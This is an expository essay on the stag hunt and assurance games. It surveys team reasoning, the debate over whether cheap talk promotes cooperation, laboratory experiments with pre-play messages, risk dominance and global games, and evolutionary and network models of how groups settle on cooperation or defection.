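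Both of them emphasized a simpler game called Hi-Lo. Suppose two players get 10 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing Low is an equilibrium, so best-reply reasoning cannot rule it out. But it is hard to believe that anyone who understood the game would hesitate to choose High, and team reasoning explains why.

Hi-Lo is weak evidence about the stag hunt, though. High is the better choice whenever the chance that the partner chooses High is above 1/11, so it is also the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. A player could therefore choose High for the same cautious reason that would make him hunt hare in Skyrms's example. Distinguishing this caution from reasoning together requires a game in which the two lead to different choices.

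Team reasoning also doesn't remove the risk. A hunter who does his part for the team still goes hungry if his partner isn't reasoning as a member of the team. In Sugden's version, a person has to do his part only if he has some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way. In Bacharach's version, the team reasoner takes into account the chance that others aren't team reasoning. The effect of this is easiest to see in a version of the stag hunt that Robert Aumann made famous.

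| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 9 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 8 | P = 7 |

Suppose that each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise defects, and that the team wants the largest total payoff. If team reasoners cooperate, the total is 18 when both players are team reasoners, 8 when only one is and 14 when neither is. The expected total is

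18ω² + 8 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 14(1 − ω)².

If team reasoners defect, the total payoff is always 14. Cooperating is better for the team when ω is above 3/4. A player who considers only his own payoff has a higher threshold, p* = 7/(1 + 7) = 7/8. The thresholds differ because a player who cooperates alone raises his partner's payoff from 7 to 8, which matters to the team but not to him. In Skyrms's game, a lone stag hunter does not benefit his partner, so the two thresholds are the same.

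Team reasoning therefore lowers the confidence a player needs only a little, or not at all. It mostly changes what he has to be confident about, from what his partner will choose to how his partner is thinking. With or without team reasoning, he needs some basis for confidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask his partner.

### Aumann's argument against talk

Economists call messages sent before play "cheap talk" if they neither directly affect payoffs nor bind anyone. Adding cheap talk to a game does not remove any of its equilibria, because the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful if the listener ignores him, and the listener has no reason to listen if the speaker babbles. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd to describe people who share a language this way. In their view, listeners start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe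 it.

A listener can test a promise in two ways. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once he thought the listener believed it, and self-signalling if he would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. "I'm going to the second restaurant" passes both tests when two people want to eat together. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once fails both, because the speaker does better by defecting even if the listener believes him, and he wants to be believed whatever he plans to do.

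In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate in his game is self-committing but not self-signalling.

| Speaker's plan | Payoff if partner cooperates | Payoff if partner defects | Gain from persuading the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Defect | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A speaker who plans to cooperate gains much from being believed, but one who plans to defect also gains something, so both will say "I will cooperate" and the listener cannot tell them apart. A listener who thought beforehand that 60% of people would cooperate should still think so after hearing the promise, but he needs an estimate of 87.5% to cooperate himself. The promise could raise his estimate that far only if no more than about a fifth of would-be defectors made it.

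The argument depends on T being larger than P. In Skyrms's game the two are equal, so a hare hunter doesn't care what his partner does and has no reason to lie. If T is smaller than P, for example because hare hunters do better together, a player who plans to defect wants his partner to defect too, so he gains by being honest.

The same objection applies to repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player who always defects earns more against a Trigger player than against another defector, so he too would like to persuade his partner to play Trigger. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms that propose to restrict their output and keep prices high. They also note that antitrust law discourages such conversations even though the proposals are not self-signalling, and that experiments generally support this caution.

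Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, gives formal support to Aumann. Lo assumes that a listener either ignores a message or takes it literally, and then repeatedly removes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In a stag hunt with T above P, the speaker never gains by announcing defection, whatever he plans to do. Everyone therefore announces cooperation, the listener learns nothing, and all four combinations of choices remain possible. When messages pass both tests, the same procedure leaves only the equilibrium the speaker likes best. Talk cannot guarantee cooperation in Aumann's game, though it may still produce it often.

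### Why a promise might still reassure

Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's reasoning forceful but suspected "that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) quotes a distinction Farrell drew earlier that helps explain why. Aumann's argument is compelling if a player decides what to do before deciding what to say, but less clear if he speaks first. A speaker who has not yet chosen, and who thinks the listener will believe him, does best by keeping his word, since he then gets 9 instead of 8. If the listener expects him to think this way, the listener has good reason to believe him. Charness considers both positions consistent. Which one holds for a given group depends on what its members believe about one another.

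To explain how such beliefs might arise, Ellingsen and Östling sort players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player chooses at random and honestly announces his choice. A level-1 player believes his partner is at level 0, a level-2 player believes his partner is at level 1, and so on. Level-0 players may exist only in other players' beliefs. Ellingsen and Östling also assume that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

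Without messages, a level-1 player in Aumann's game expects his partner to choose at random, so he expects 4.5 from cooperating and 7.5 from defecting. He defects, and so does everyone at a higher level. If one player can send a message, a level-1 listener believes it because he takes the sender for an honest level-0 player. A level-2 sender foresees this, announces cooperation and cooperates. A level-2 listener who hears the announcement also takes it as honest and cooperates. The promise leads to cooperation even though a defector could have profited from making it, because nobody in this version of the model plans to defect while promising to cooperate.

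One-way talk still fails if the sender is at level 1. He believes that his listener will choose at random regardless of the message, so he says he will defect and does. Ellingsen and Östling calculate that average payoffs in Aumann's game are higher when both players send messages than when only one does, provided that fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1. Messages affect play in the model only because players slightly prefer to tell the truth.

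### Experiments with messages

Experimenters usually let players send a single prepared statement of what they intend to do. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a stag hunt with R = 1,000, S = 0 and both T and P equal to 800. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated in 0% of pairs when neither could send a message, 53% when one could and 90% when both could. With one-way messages, the rate had been 65% in the first 11 rounds. Two-way messages may have done more because a one-way sender hears nothing back and has to guess whether the listener believed him.

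Since T equals P in this game, a player who plans to defect gains nothing by pretending they will cooperate, so the results do not test Aumann's argument. To test it, Clark and colleagues had 160 people at the University of Manchester play either Cooper's game or one with R = 1,000, S = 0, T = 900 and P = 700, which has the same structure as Aumann's. Each person played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, knowing they were free to choose differently.

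| | Cooper's game (T = P) | Aumann's type (T > P) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperate, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Share of announcements that promised cooperation | 85.5% | 81% |
| Agreements to cooperate that both players kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |
| Pairs with mismatched choices, no messages | 30% | 27% |
| Pairs with mismatched choices, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |

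People made nearly the same promises in both games but kept far fewer of them in the second, where a defector could gain by being believed. This strongly supports Aumann. Confusion over conflicting announcements can explain little of the result, because most of the failures in the second game came after both players had promised to cooperate. The threshold belief is slightly higher in that game, at 0.875 compared with 0.8, but this probably explains little, because people behaved very similarly in the two games without messages.

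In the second game, messages raised the share of cooperative choices from 19% to 42%, whereas Aumann's argument implies they should have had no effect. Cooperation was still too rare to be worthwhile, and many players who trusted a promise got nothing. The outcomes imply that average earnings fell slightly, from about 649 points a round without messages to about 638 with them. In Cooper's game, messages raised average earnings from about 684 points to 886.

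The broken agreements are also evidence against Ellingsen and Östling's model, in which any two players above level 0 cooperate once both have promised to. But the model describes people playing a game for the first time, and these figures cover all ten rounds, so players could have learned from earlier broken agreements.

Clark and colleagues then tried a game in which a defector gains by being honest, with T = 700 and P = 900. Players mostly did as they said, keeping 21 of 22 agreements to defect and 18 of 25 to cooperate. But only about half of the announcements promised cooperation, and the players settled on mutual defection. Announcing defection brought a higher expected payoff, given how others responded, because mutual defection yielded 900 and mutual cooperation only 1,000. Credible messages can therefore help people settle on the worse equilibrium if it is safe and nearly as good.

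### When one player speaks and the other listens

Charness tested Aumann's argument in Barcelona and got a very different result. In his stag hunts, R was 90, T was 80 and P was 70, while S was 50, 10 or 0, so the threshold was 0.67, 0.86 or 0.88 respectively. Participants played ten rounds with changing partners. In each round, one member of every pair marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a slip of paper. The experimenters passed the slip to the other member, and then both chose.

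Senders promised to cooperate 95% of the time, and 94% of those promises were true. Both players cooperated in 86% of pairs, compared with 16% when nobody could send messages. The size of S barely affected how well the messages worked. Even in the riskiest version, 89% of the senders who promised to cooperate did so, which was just enough to justify believing them.

Participants kept their promises in the stag hunt because they expected the listener to cooperate, which made cooperating in their own interest. To check whether they simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness used a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only 10% of those who promised did so, which shows that participants were willing to break a written promise when they gained by it.

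He also tested Farrell's distinction by having senders choose their action before writing the message, with the listener aware of the order. With the S = 10 payoffs, both players now cooperated in only 38% of pairs. Senders claimed to have cooperated in 84 of the 85 cases where they had, but also in 63 of the 95 cases where they had defected. A claim of cooperation thus raised the chance that the sender had cooperated from 47% to 57%, but a listener needed at least 86% to do better by cooperating. This result is close to Aumann's prediction that the message would reveal nothing.

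Cooperation varied widely between groups. Charness divided the participants into groups of six who played only with one another. When players chose their action before sending the message, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped cooperating almost entirely, and two were still mixed at the end. If each group counts as one observation, these results differ from those with the message first, but not reliably from those without messages. Six groups are too few to settle whether a message sent after the choice increases cooperation.

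Charness found much more cooperation than Clark and colleagues did in Manchester. The order of speaking and choosing cannot explain the difference, since participants in both studies spoke first. The payoffs cannot explain it either. When Charness ran further sessions with the Manchester payoffs and one-way messages, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs, compared with 18.5% in Manchester. The remaining differences are that the Manchester players both sent messages at once, used computers instead of paper, and were different people. Charness suggests that a promise may be harder to interpret when each player is making one while waiting for the other's.

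Other experiments do not consistently favor either one-way or two-way messages. Ellingsen and Östling report that Burton, Loomes and Sefton, using a stag hunt with somewhat different payoffs from Cooper's, found mutual cooperation in 52% of pairs with one-way messages and 34% with two-way messages, the reverse of Cooper's ranking. This reversal fits the idea that a single speaker is more convincing when a defector could gain by lying, while two speakers reassure each other better when he could not. But results varied a good deal between sessions in both experiments, so it is uncertain whether the payoffs are responsible.

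In almost all these experiments, people cooperated more when they could talk. The results also count against the stronger claim that rational players will find the better equilibrium by reasoning alone. Without messages, both players cooperated in no more than 16% of pairs in the experiments of Cooper, Clark and Charness, although everyone could see which outcome was best for both. Participants cooperated more in John Duffy and Nick Feltovich's *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, where, according to Ellingsen and Östling, both players cooperated in 61% of pairs without messages and 84% with one-way messages. Team reasoning may still describe how some people think, but in most of these games too few players acted on it unprompted to make cooperating worthwhile.

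### Talk in larger groups

When a group needs everyone's cooperation, every member has to communicate. Ellingsen and Östling consider games in which each player picks a number, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number picked, and all do best if all pick the highest. In their model, players who think at least two steps ahead always reach that outcome if every member sends a message that all the others receive. If one member stays silent, the others have no basis for predicting his choice, which alone can lower everyone's payoff. Ellingsen and Östling cite a review by Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber that drew a similar conclusion from experiments, finding that large groups can solve the problem by talking, but only if everyone sends a message and knows what the others sent.

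A promise to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is not self-signalling, so the four-person groups that Boczoń and colleagues allowed to exchange messages provide a further test. Almost everyone still cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 3/4. When the chance was 1/2, the promise was also barely self-committing, and most people did not cooperate. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, promises failed almost completely. In both experiments, talk did little when the speaker had little or no reason to keep his word even if the others believed him.

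## The view that doubt about others favours the safer outcome

Players may know all the payoffs and see which outcome is best for everyone, yet still not know what the others will choose. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. Many theorists think it leads players to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in Skyrms's game (R = 4, S = 0, T = P = 3) is mutual defection.

Van Damme and Carlsson object that arguments for the better equilibrium come close to assuming that the group reasons as a single agent. They want an explanation that starts from what each individual has reason to do.

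### Comparing what each player stands to lose

Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance compares what each player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. That loss is P − S = 3 at mutual defection and R − T = 1 at mutual cooperation. Because the two players' losses can differ in other games, the test multiplies them, which gives 9 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. The equilibrium with the larger product, here mutual defection, is risk-dominant. The product comes from John Nash's work on bargainers who get an outcome only if they both propose it, and Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would reproduce his solution.

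Harsanyi and Selten connected these losses with what players will do by imagining an outside observer who doesn't know how likely each hunter thinks his partner is to hunt stag, and who treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Since a hunter goes for the stag only if he puts that probability above 3/4, the observer gives him a 1/4 chance of doing so, which is the size of cooperation's basin of attraction. If the hunters adopt this forecast about each other, each expects 1 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so both hunt hare. With a threshold below one half, the same steps would lead both to the stag.

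The weak point is the even spread of beliefs, which van Damme and Carlsson consider somewhat ad hoc.

In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) estimated how probable each equilibrium was from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, and took the most probable equilibrium as the solution. He gave up the priority that he and Selten had given to payoff dominance, probably because he started from these individual incentives. The gain from moving together from hare to stag, R − P, is not an incentive for either hunter, because neither can make the move for both.

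### Global games

A different argument derives the players' doubt instead of assuming it. In a global game, the payoffs vary randomly within a range, and each player observes them with a slight error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two choices, even a tiny error leads rational players to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

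Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare is worth θ, and each hunter estimates θ by looking around the forest. Before they look, every value of θ in a wide range is equally likely. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 0.1 of θ.

Whatever he expects of his partner, a hunter hunts hare if his estimate is above 4 and stag if it is below 0, which means that hares take more effort to catch than they are worth.

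A hunter whose estimate is 3.9 would hunt stag if he were sure of his partner, because 4 is more than 3.9. But the partner's estimate has a 24% chance of being above 4, in which case the partner will certainly hunt hare. Hunting stag is therefore worth at most 76% of 4, or about 3.04, so the hunter chooses hare. The same reasoning applies to every estimate down to 3.78.

Both hunters can work this out. A hunter whose estimate is 3.7 now knows that his partner will hunt hare at any estimate above 3.78, not just above 4. That makes the hare the better choice for him too, and the boundary moves down to 3.60. The same reasoning works upwards from the other extreme. A hunter whose estimate is 0.1 knows there is a 24% chance that his partner's is below 0, which makes the stag worth at least 0.96 to him.

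| Rounds of reasoning | Hunt hare if the estimate is above | Hunt stag if the estimate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.78 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 1.98 |

The boundaries converge on 2. To see why, suppose that both hunters switch from stag to hare at the same estimate, k. A hunter whose own estimate is exactly k thinks his partner's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so he gives the partner an even chance of hunting stag. He therefore expects 2 from the stag and k from the hare. These must be equal at the point where he switches, so k is 2. Risk dominance is defined using the same even odds, but here they follow from the boundary hunter's uncertainty about his partner's estimate.

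In Skyrms's game a hare is worth 3, so both hunters choose it within seven rounds of reasoning. If a hare were worth 1.5, both would hunt stag. Doubt therefore favours the hare only when a hare is worth more than half a share of the stag.

A smaller error shortens each step, so the hunters need more rounds, but the boundaries still meet at 2. If there is no error, both equilibria come back for every θ between 0 and 4. An error too small to matter to either hunter's income can eliminate an equilibrium because it prevents common knowledge of the facts. If both estimates are close to 3, each hunter is practically certain that a hare is worth less than 4 and that his partner thinks so too. Common knowledge would also require that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end. Far enough along this chain, the hunters cannot rule out a hunter who hunts hare whatever his partner does, and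 that possibility affects the choice at every earlier step.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe how a "grain of doubt" can have large consequences, and note that van Damme has linked this idea to Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks. Schelling made the same point without mathematics when he remarked that a little nervousness could destroy a peace that both countries want.

The result for two players holds for many prior beliefs and error distributions, provided that players consider extreme cases possible, in which one choice is best whatever others do. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a more general condition. It compares how confident players must be in each other to play their parts in an equilibrium against how far doubt can spread through their information. This condition also applies to games without extreme cases, so they are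 not always essential.

### How much depends on the kind of doubt

Reasoning through fifty rounds of "he thinks that I think" would be difficult for a hunter. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his hunters with much less rationality, since he described them as not even thinking of the next day. Morris and Shin reply that players don't need to go through this reasoning. A player who assumes his partner is equally likely to choose either action, and picks the better response, will act as the theory predicts. The level-1 players in Ellingsen and Östling's model do this. The reply makes the prediction more believable for ordinary people, but it depends on their holding something like this belief, which experiments would have to test.

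A more serious difficulty is that the hunters must be unsure about the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson consider another forest, where each hunter has a small chance, independent of the other's luck, of finding a hare worth more to him than a share of the stag. Otherwise his safe option is worth the usual 3. If the chance of finding such a hare is no more than 25%, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag unless they find one, because each hunter's partner is then at least 75% likely to hunt stag. Always hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty does not single out either one. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right model depends on the situation. Their argument for risk dominance fits hunters who are judging a shared condition, such as the number of hares in the forest, better than hunters with private temptations.

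The argument also requires the hunters to judge θ separately. If someone announced its exact value to both of them together, they would be playing the ordinary stag hunt, with its two equilibria. Morris and Shin use this point to explain why financial markets can react strongly when a central banker repeats what everyone already knows. Traders who care about each other's reactions learn from a public statement what the others have heard.

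With more than two players, different ways of modelling doubt give different answers. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson compare the global game with three other rules, all of which put the switch at 2 for a pair. For a party of ten in which everyone is needed and each gets 4 if all cooperate, the rules give these results.

| Rule | A hunter's view of the other nine | Mutual defection selected if a hare is worth more than |
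|---|---|---|
| Werner Güth's comparison of deviation losses | They act as a block, with even odds | 2.00 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each decides independently, with the odds the outside observer would give | 0.70 |
| Global game | Any number of cooperators from none to nine is equally likely | 0.40 |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance to deviation | Each decides independently, with even odds | 0.01 |

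Skyrms's hare is worth 3, so all four rules select mutual defection in his example. They disagree when the safe option is worth little, and the answer then depends on how closely a hunter expects the others' choices to be linked. It also depends heavily on the requirement that every hunter take part. If the payoff from the stag instead rises steadily with the share of hunters who take part, the global game for ten players switches to mutual defection when the hare is worth more than 2.2, rather than 0.40.

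*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the theory to any number of players and choices, in games where a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. A single outcome still survives as the errors shrink, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors, so the link with risk dominance does not hold in every larger game.

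### Evolution with occasional mistakes

Another argument for the same equilibrium assumes that players do almost no reasoning. People in a population meet at random and choose the best reply to what others have been doing. Without mistakes, they would stay in whichever equilibrium they reached first. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) added a small chance that a person does something other than the best reply. Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that these errors can represent slips, newcomers who don't know the local custom, or deliberate experiments.

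Suppose 100 people play Skyrms's game, with p* = 3/4. If they all hunt hare, stag becomes the best reply only if about 75 of them err at the same time. If they all hunt stag, about 25 simultaneous errors are enough to make hare the best reply, and the rest then switch to hare.

Suppose that each person errs independently with probability ε. Each additional error a change requires multiplies its probability by roughly ε. Leaving defection takes 75 errors, and leaving cooperation takes 25. There are as many ways to pick 75 people out of 100 as to pick 25, so leaving defection is about ε^50 times as likely as leaving cooperation. With an error rate of 1%, that ratio is 1 in 10^100. The population moves back and forth between the equilibria forever but spends nearly all its time defecting. As errors become rarer, the share of time spent at the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches 100%.

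In 1993, Peyton Young modelled people in different roles, such as buyers and sellers. In each period, one person from each role plays the game after seeing a random sample of recent plays. Nobody needs to know the whole history or how the others think. Weidenholzer reports that in games with two choices, Young's populations also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

Accidents upset cooperation more easily than they upset the safer outcome, so the conclusion holds even if players are neither pessimistic nor uncertain about the payoffs. The view is convincing largely because players with very different mental abilities reach the same outcome.

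### How long is the long run?

Even the easier of the two changes can take an extremely long time. With 100 people and an error rate of 1%, the chance that at least 25 err in the same round is about 1 in 10^27. At one round per second, a cooperating population would last on average about two billion times the present age of the universe, and larger populations would last longer. Such a group stays where it began for any period that matters to its members, so the long-run forecast is of little use.

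Mailath and colleagues recognised the problem. Weidenholzer recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient. So many people use it that they are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time by changing their minds independently.

Glenn Ellison answered that people often deal with a few neighbours rather than the whole population. In his model they stand in a circle, and each plays only with those nearest to him. Suppose that each of the 100 hunters has one neighbour on either side and that all are hunting stag. A hunter needs to be 75% sure of company to hunt stag, so he will hunt hare if even one of his two neighbours does. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each therefore keeps hunting hare because the other does. The hunters on either side of the pair then switch too, and hare hunting spreads in both directions until everyone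 hunts hare.

With an error rate of 1%, a pair of adjacent errors occurs about once in a hundred rounds, and the spread takes about fifty more. The change back is much harder because a group of stag hunters shrinks from its edges and any two adjacent hare hunters can restart the spread. At least 50 people must therefore err at once to end mutual defection. The expected wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium no longer grows with the size of the population.

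Ellison's answer is convincing for people whose dealings are local, such as neighbours who share tools or firms that trade with a handful of partners. It doesn't apply to a population in which everyone deals with everyone else, where the starting point can matter for longer than a human lifetime.

### Which mistakes people make

The count of 75 errors against 25 is decisive only if people err equally often in both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, doubted this. If errors are experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. People in the worse equilibrium may experiment more, hoping to reach the better one.

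Their example has R = 8, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 6, which gives a threshold of 0.6. With equal error rates, a large population spends nearly all its time defecting. If people instead err at rate ε when defection prevails but only at rate ε^a when cooperation does, the prediction for a large population reverses once a exceeds 3/2. For example, if defectors err 1% of the time, cooperators would have to err less than once in a thousand choices for the prediction to reverse.

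For Skyrms's payoffs, the required difference is much greater. Leaving defection takes 75 errors at rate ε, and leaving cooperation takes 25 at rate ε^a, so a has to exceed 3. If hare hunters err 1% of the time, stag hunters would have to err less than once in a million choices. The objection is therefore strongest when the threshold is just above one half, and weaker for very risky hunts.

Bergin and Lipman also proved that if error rates may vary freely with what the population is doing, suitable small rates can produce any long-run division of time between the equilibria. They concede that the original prediction still holds if the rates always stay in a fixed proportion, for example if cooperators err a tenth as often as defectors however rare errors become. But they see no reason to require this without a theory of why people make mistakes. Their result shows that knowing only that people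 sometimes err is not enough to choose between the equilibria, so the result does not favour cooperation.

Weidenholzer describes a reply by In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Ákos Valentinyi, which again relies on people interacting with their neighbours. In Ellison's circle, leaving cooperation takes the same number of errors whatever the population, while leaving defection takes more errors as the population grows. A given difference in error rates, such as ε against ε^3, can therefore reverse the prediction in a small circle but not in a sufficiently large one.

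The prediction can also change if players have an extra option that none of them should ever choose. Weidenholzer illustrates this objection, due to Kim and Wong, by adding a third choice to a stag hunt. Whoever makes this choice always does worse than with either of the others, and it hurts partners who hunt hare twice as much as partners who hunt stag. If the harm is large enough, one person choosing it by mistake can turn everyone else from hare to stag. Here too, the risk-dominant equilibrium is harder to dislodge in a large circle, because one person can harm only his neighbours.

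### Copying the successful

All these replies assume that people choose the best action given what others are doing. People may instead copy whoever did best. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied a population whose members each meet one random partner per round and then copy the most successful, and found that it ends up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Weidenholzer explains the result with a simplified rule in which each player copies whoever had the highest payoff in the last round. Suppose that 100 people are hunting hare and two of them try the stag by mistake. Sooner or later, two people who make this mistake will meet, and they will get 4 each while everyone else gets 3. The others will then copy them, so two errors are enough to end defection, compared with about 75 for best-reply players. Undoing cooperation takes at least 50 simultaneous errors, because if even one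 pair of stag hunters remained, it would again have the highest payoff.

People who follow this rule pay attention to the pair who shared a stag and ignore the stag hunters who went home with nothing. In support of the rule, Weidenholzer cites experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev in which high recent payoffs attracted people even to options with a low expected return. The result also depends on what people compare. In Mailath and colleagues' original model, everyone plays everyone else in each round and people copy the choice with the higher average payoff. Failed hunts then count too, and the population returns to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

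When players imitate their neighbours, the outcome can depend on how many neighbours each has. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer placed imitators in Ellison's circle and let them see only the people they played with. With one neighbour on each side, hare hunting, the risk-dominant equilibrium, still prevails. Two adjacent stag hunters earn 4 each, because each also meets a hare hunter, while every hare hunter earns 6. With three neighbours on each side, cooperation can spread from six stag hunters in a row. The two in the middle each meet five other stag hunters and earn 20, compared with 18 for a hare hunter, and the hare hunters at the edge of the group can see and copy them.

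## The view that past behaviour and choice of partners decide the outcome

Under the same payoffs, the imitators in Weidenholzer's circle could end up hunting either stag or hare, depending on how many neighbours each had. Some theorists conclude from such results that the payoffs of an assurance game determine which outcomes are stable, but the outcome a particular group reaches depends on how its members first behaved and on who deals with whom.

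### Where the group starts

The replicator equation is the most thoroughly studied model of how behaviour spreads through a large population. Let x be the share of cooperators, and suppose that people meet at random. The share then changes at the rate

x' = x(1 − x)[(R − T)x − (P − S)(1 − x)].

The expression in square brackets is the cooperators' lead in average payoff, calculated as for the threshold belief but with x in place of p. It is negative when defectors do better. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, explain that the equation can describe imitation. People occasionally compare their payoff with someone else's and adopt that person's choice at a rate that depends on the difference in payoffs. A comparison can change someone's choice only if the two people chose differently, which is why the equation includes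 x(1 − x). In biology, the same equation describes more successful types leaving more offspring.

With Skyrms's payoffs (R = 4, S = 0, T = P = 3), the equation becomes x' = x(1 − x)(4x − 3). The share of cooperators, x, changes at a rate of −0.042 when 70% of the population cooperates and +0.032 when 80% does, so the gap between two such populations widens quickly.

| Time | Cooperators in a group that starts at 70% | Cooperators in a group that starts at 80% |
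|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 63% | 84% |
| 2 | 43% | 89% |
| 3 | 9% | 94% |
| 4 | 1% | 97% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 99% |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If people compared payoffs twice as often, both groups would change twice as fast but reach the same outcomes.

A population that starts with more than 3/4 stag hunters ends up all hunting stag, and one that starts with fewer ends up all hunting hare. This dividing line equals the threshold belief p*, although players in this model hold no beliefs. Skyrms asks how a population of hare hunters could become stag hunters under these dynamics, and answers that it can't. Rare mistakes would make the change possible, but in a large population whose members meet at random, such mistakes favour hare hunting.

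### Meeting one's own kind

Rather than meeting at random, people usually deal more with relatives, neighbours and friends, who often behave as they do. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, model this by assuming that a fraction r of each person's meetings are with someone who makes the same choice, while the rest are random.

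A stag hunter then finds another stag hunter with probability r + (1 − r)x. In the running example he does better than a hare hunter if this probability is above 3/4, so cooperation grows when

x > (0.75 − r)/(1 − r).

If r is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.69, and the group that started with 70% cooperators now ends up cooperating. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Once r is above 0.75, cooperation spreads however few cooperators there are.

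Iyer and Killingback's general equation also includes R − P, the payoff gap between the two equilibria. When people meet their own kind, cooperators get R and defectors get P, so a larger gap helps cooperation. Under random meeting, the game with R = 10, T = 9, P = 3 and S = 0 has the same threshold as Skyrms's game. When r is 0.2, however, its threshold is 0.31, compared with 0.69 in Skyrms's game.

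Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, argues that every explanation of how cooperation evolves in a true prisoner's dilemma relies on cooperators meeting each other more often than they would by chance. If meetings become random, defectors take over. In an assurance game, cooperators need these extra meetings only until they are common enough to do well when meetings are random.

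He illustrates this with Arthur Robson's idea of a "secret handshake". Suppose a few newcomers join a population of hare hunters and use a signal that nobody else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who returns the signal and hare with everyone else. They earn 3 against the hare hunters and 4 with each other, so their numbers grow. Once stag hunting is established, it can continue even if the signal stops working. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors could gain by copying the signal.

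### Learning whom to visit

In Iyer and Killingback's model, r is a fixed parameter. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, instead let people learn whom to meet. Each member of a small group gives every other member a weight, initially 1. Each morning, he visits one of them, chosen with probability proportional to weight. Visitor and host then play a stag hunt with Skyrms's payoffs divided by four, so that a share of a stag is worth 1 and a hare 0.75. Each adds his payoff to the weight he gives the other.

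Suppose five members always hunt stag and five always hunt hare. A stag hunter has a 44% chance of visiting another stag hunter on the first morning. Each hunt with a stag hunter adds 1 to that partner's weight, and hunts with hare hunters add nothing. The chance rises to 74% after ten successful hunts and 95% after a hundred.

Hare hunters also come to visit each other, even though they earn the same with any partner. This happens because stag hunters gradually stop visiting them, while other hare hunters continue to. Each of those visits increases the weight a hare hunter gives his visitor, which makes a return visit more likely. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that if nobody changes his choice or forgets past payoffs, stag hunters eventually visit only stag hunters, and hare hunters only hare hunters.

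This sorting can happen quickly. Pemantle and Skyrms's *Network formation by reinforcement learning* simulates six stag hunters and six hare hunters who form parties of three, choosing partners by weights that build up from earlier hunts and fade each round. When half of each weight faded every round, a stag hunter's chance of choosing a hare hunter usually fell below 0.5% within 25 rounds. When only 1% faded, this took about 100 rounds. Hare hunters sorted themselves more slowly, and fast forgetting could leave them attached to stag hunters by accident. When half of each weight faded, at least one hare hunter was still hunting with a stag hunter after 10,000 rounds in 384 of 1,000 simulations. This never happened when a tenth faded.

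Stag hunters who have found each other earn more than anyone else, so others have reason to copy them. Skyrms and Pemantle added copying to their model of visits by giving individuals a small chance in each round of switching to whichever choice had been more successful in the previous round. When that chance was 1%, 71% of simulations ended after 1,000 rounds with everyone hunting stag, and the rest ended with everyone hunting hare. When it was 10%, only 22% ended with everyone hunting stag.

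The difference comes from what people see early on. While an evenly divided group still meets more or less at random, hare hunters do better, so anyone who switches early will probably switch to hare. Stag hunting spreads only if stag hunters find each other before too many of them switch. When Skyrms and Pemantle set the initial weights at 1,000 instead of 1, a good hunt hardly changed whom people visited, so fewer than 1% of simulations ended with everyone hunting stag, at either speed of switching.

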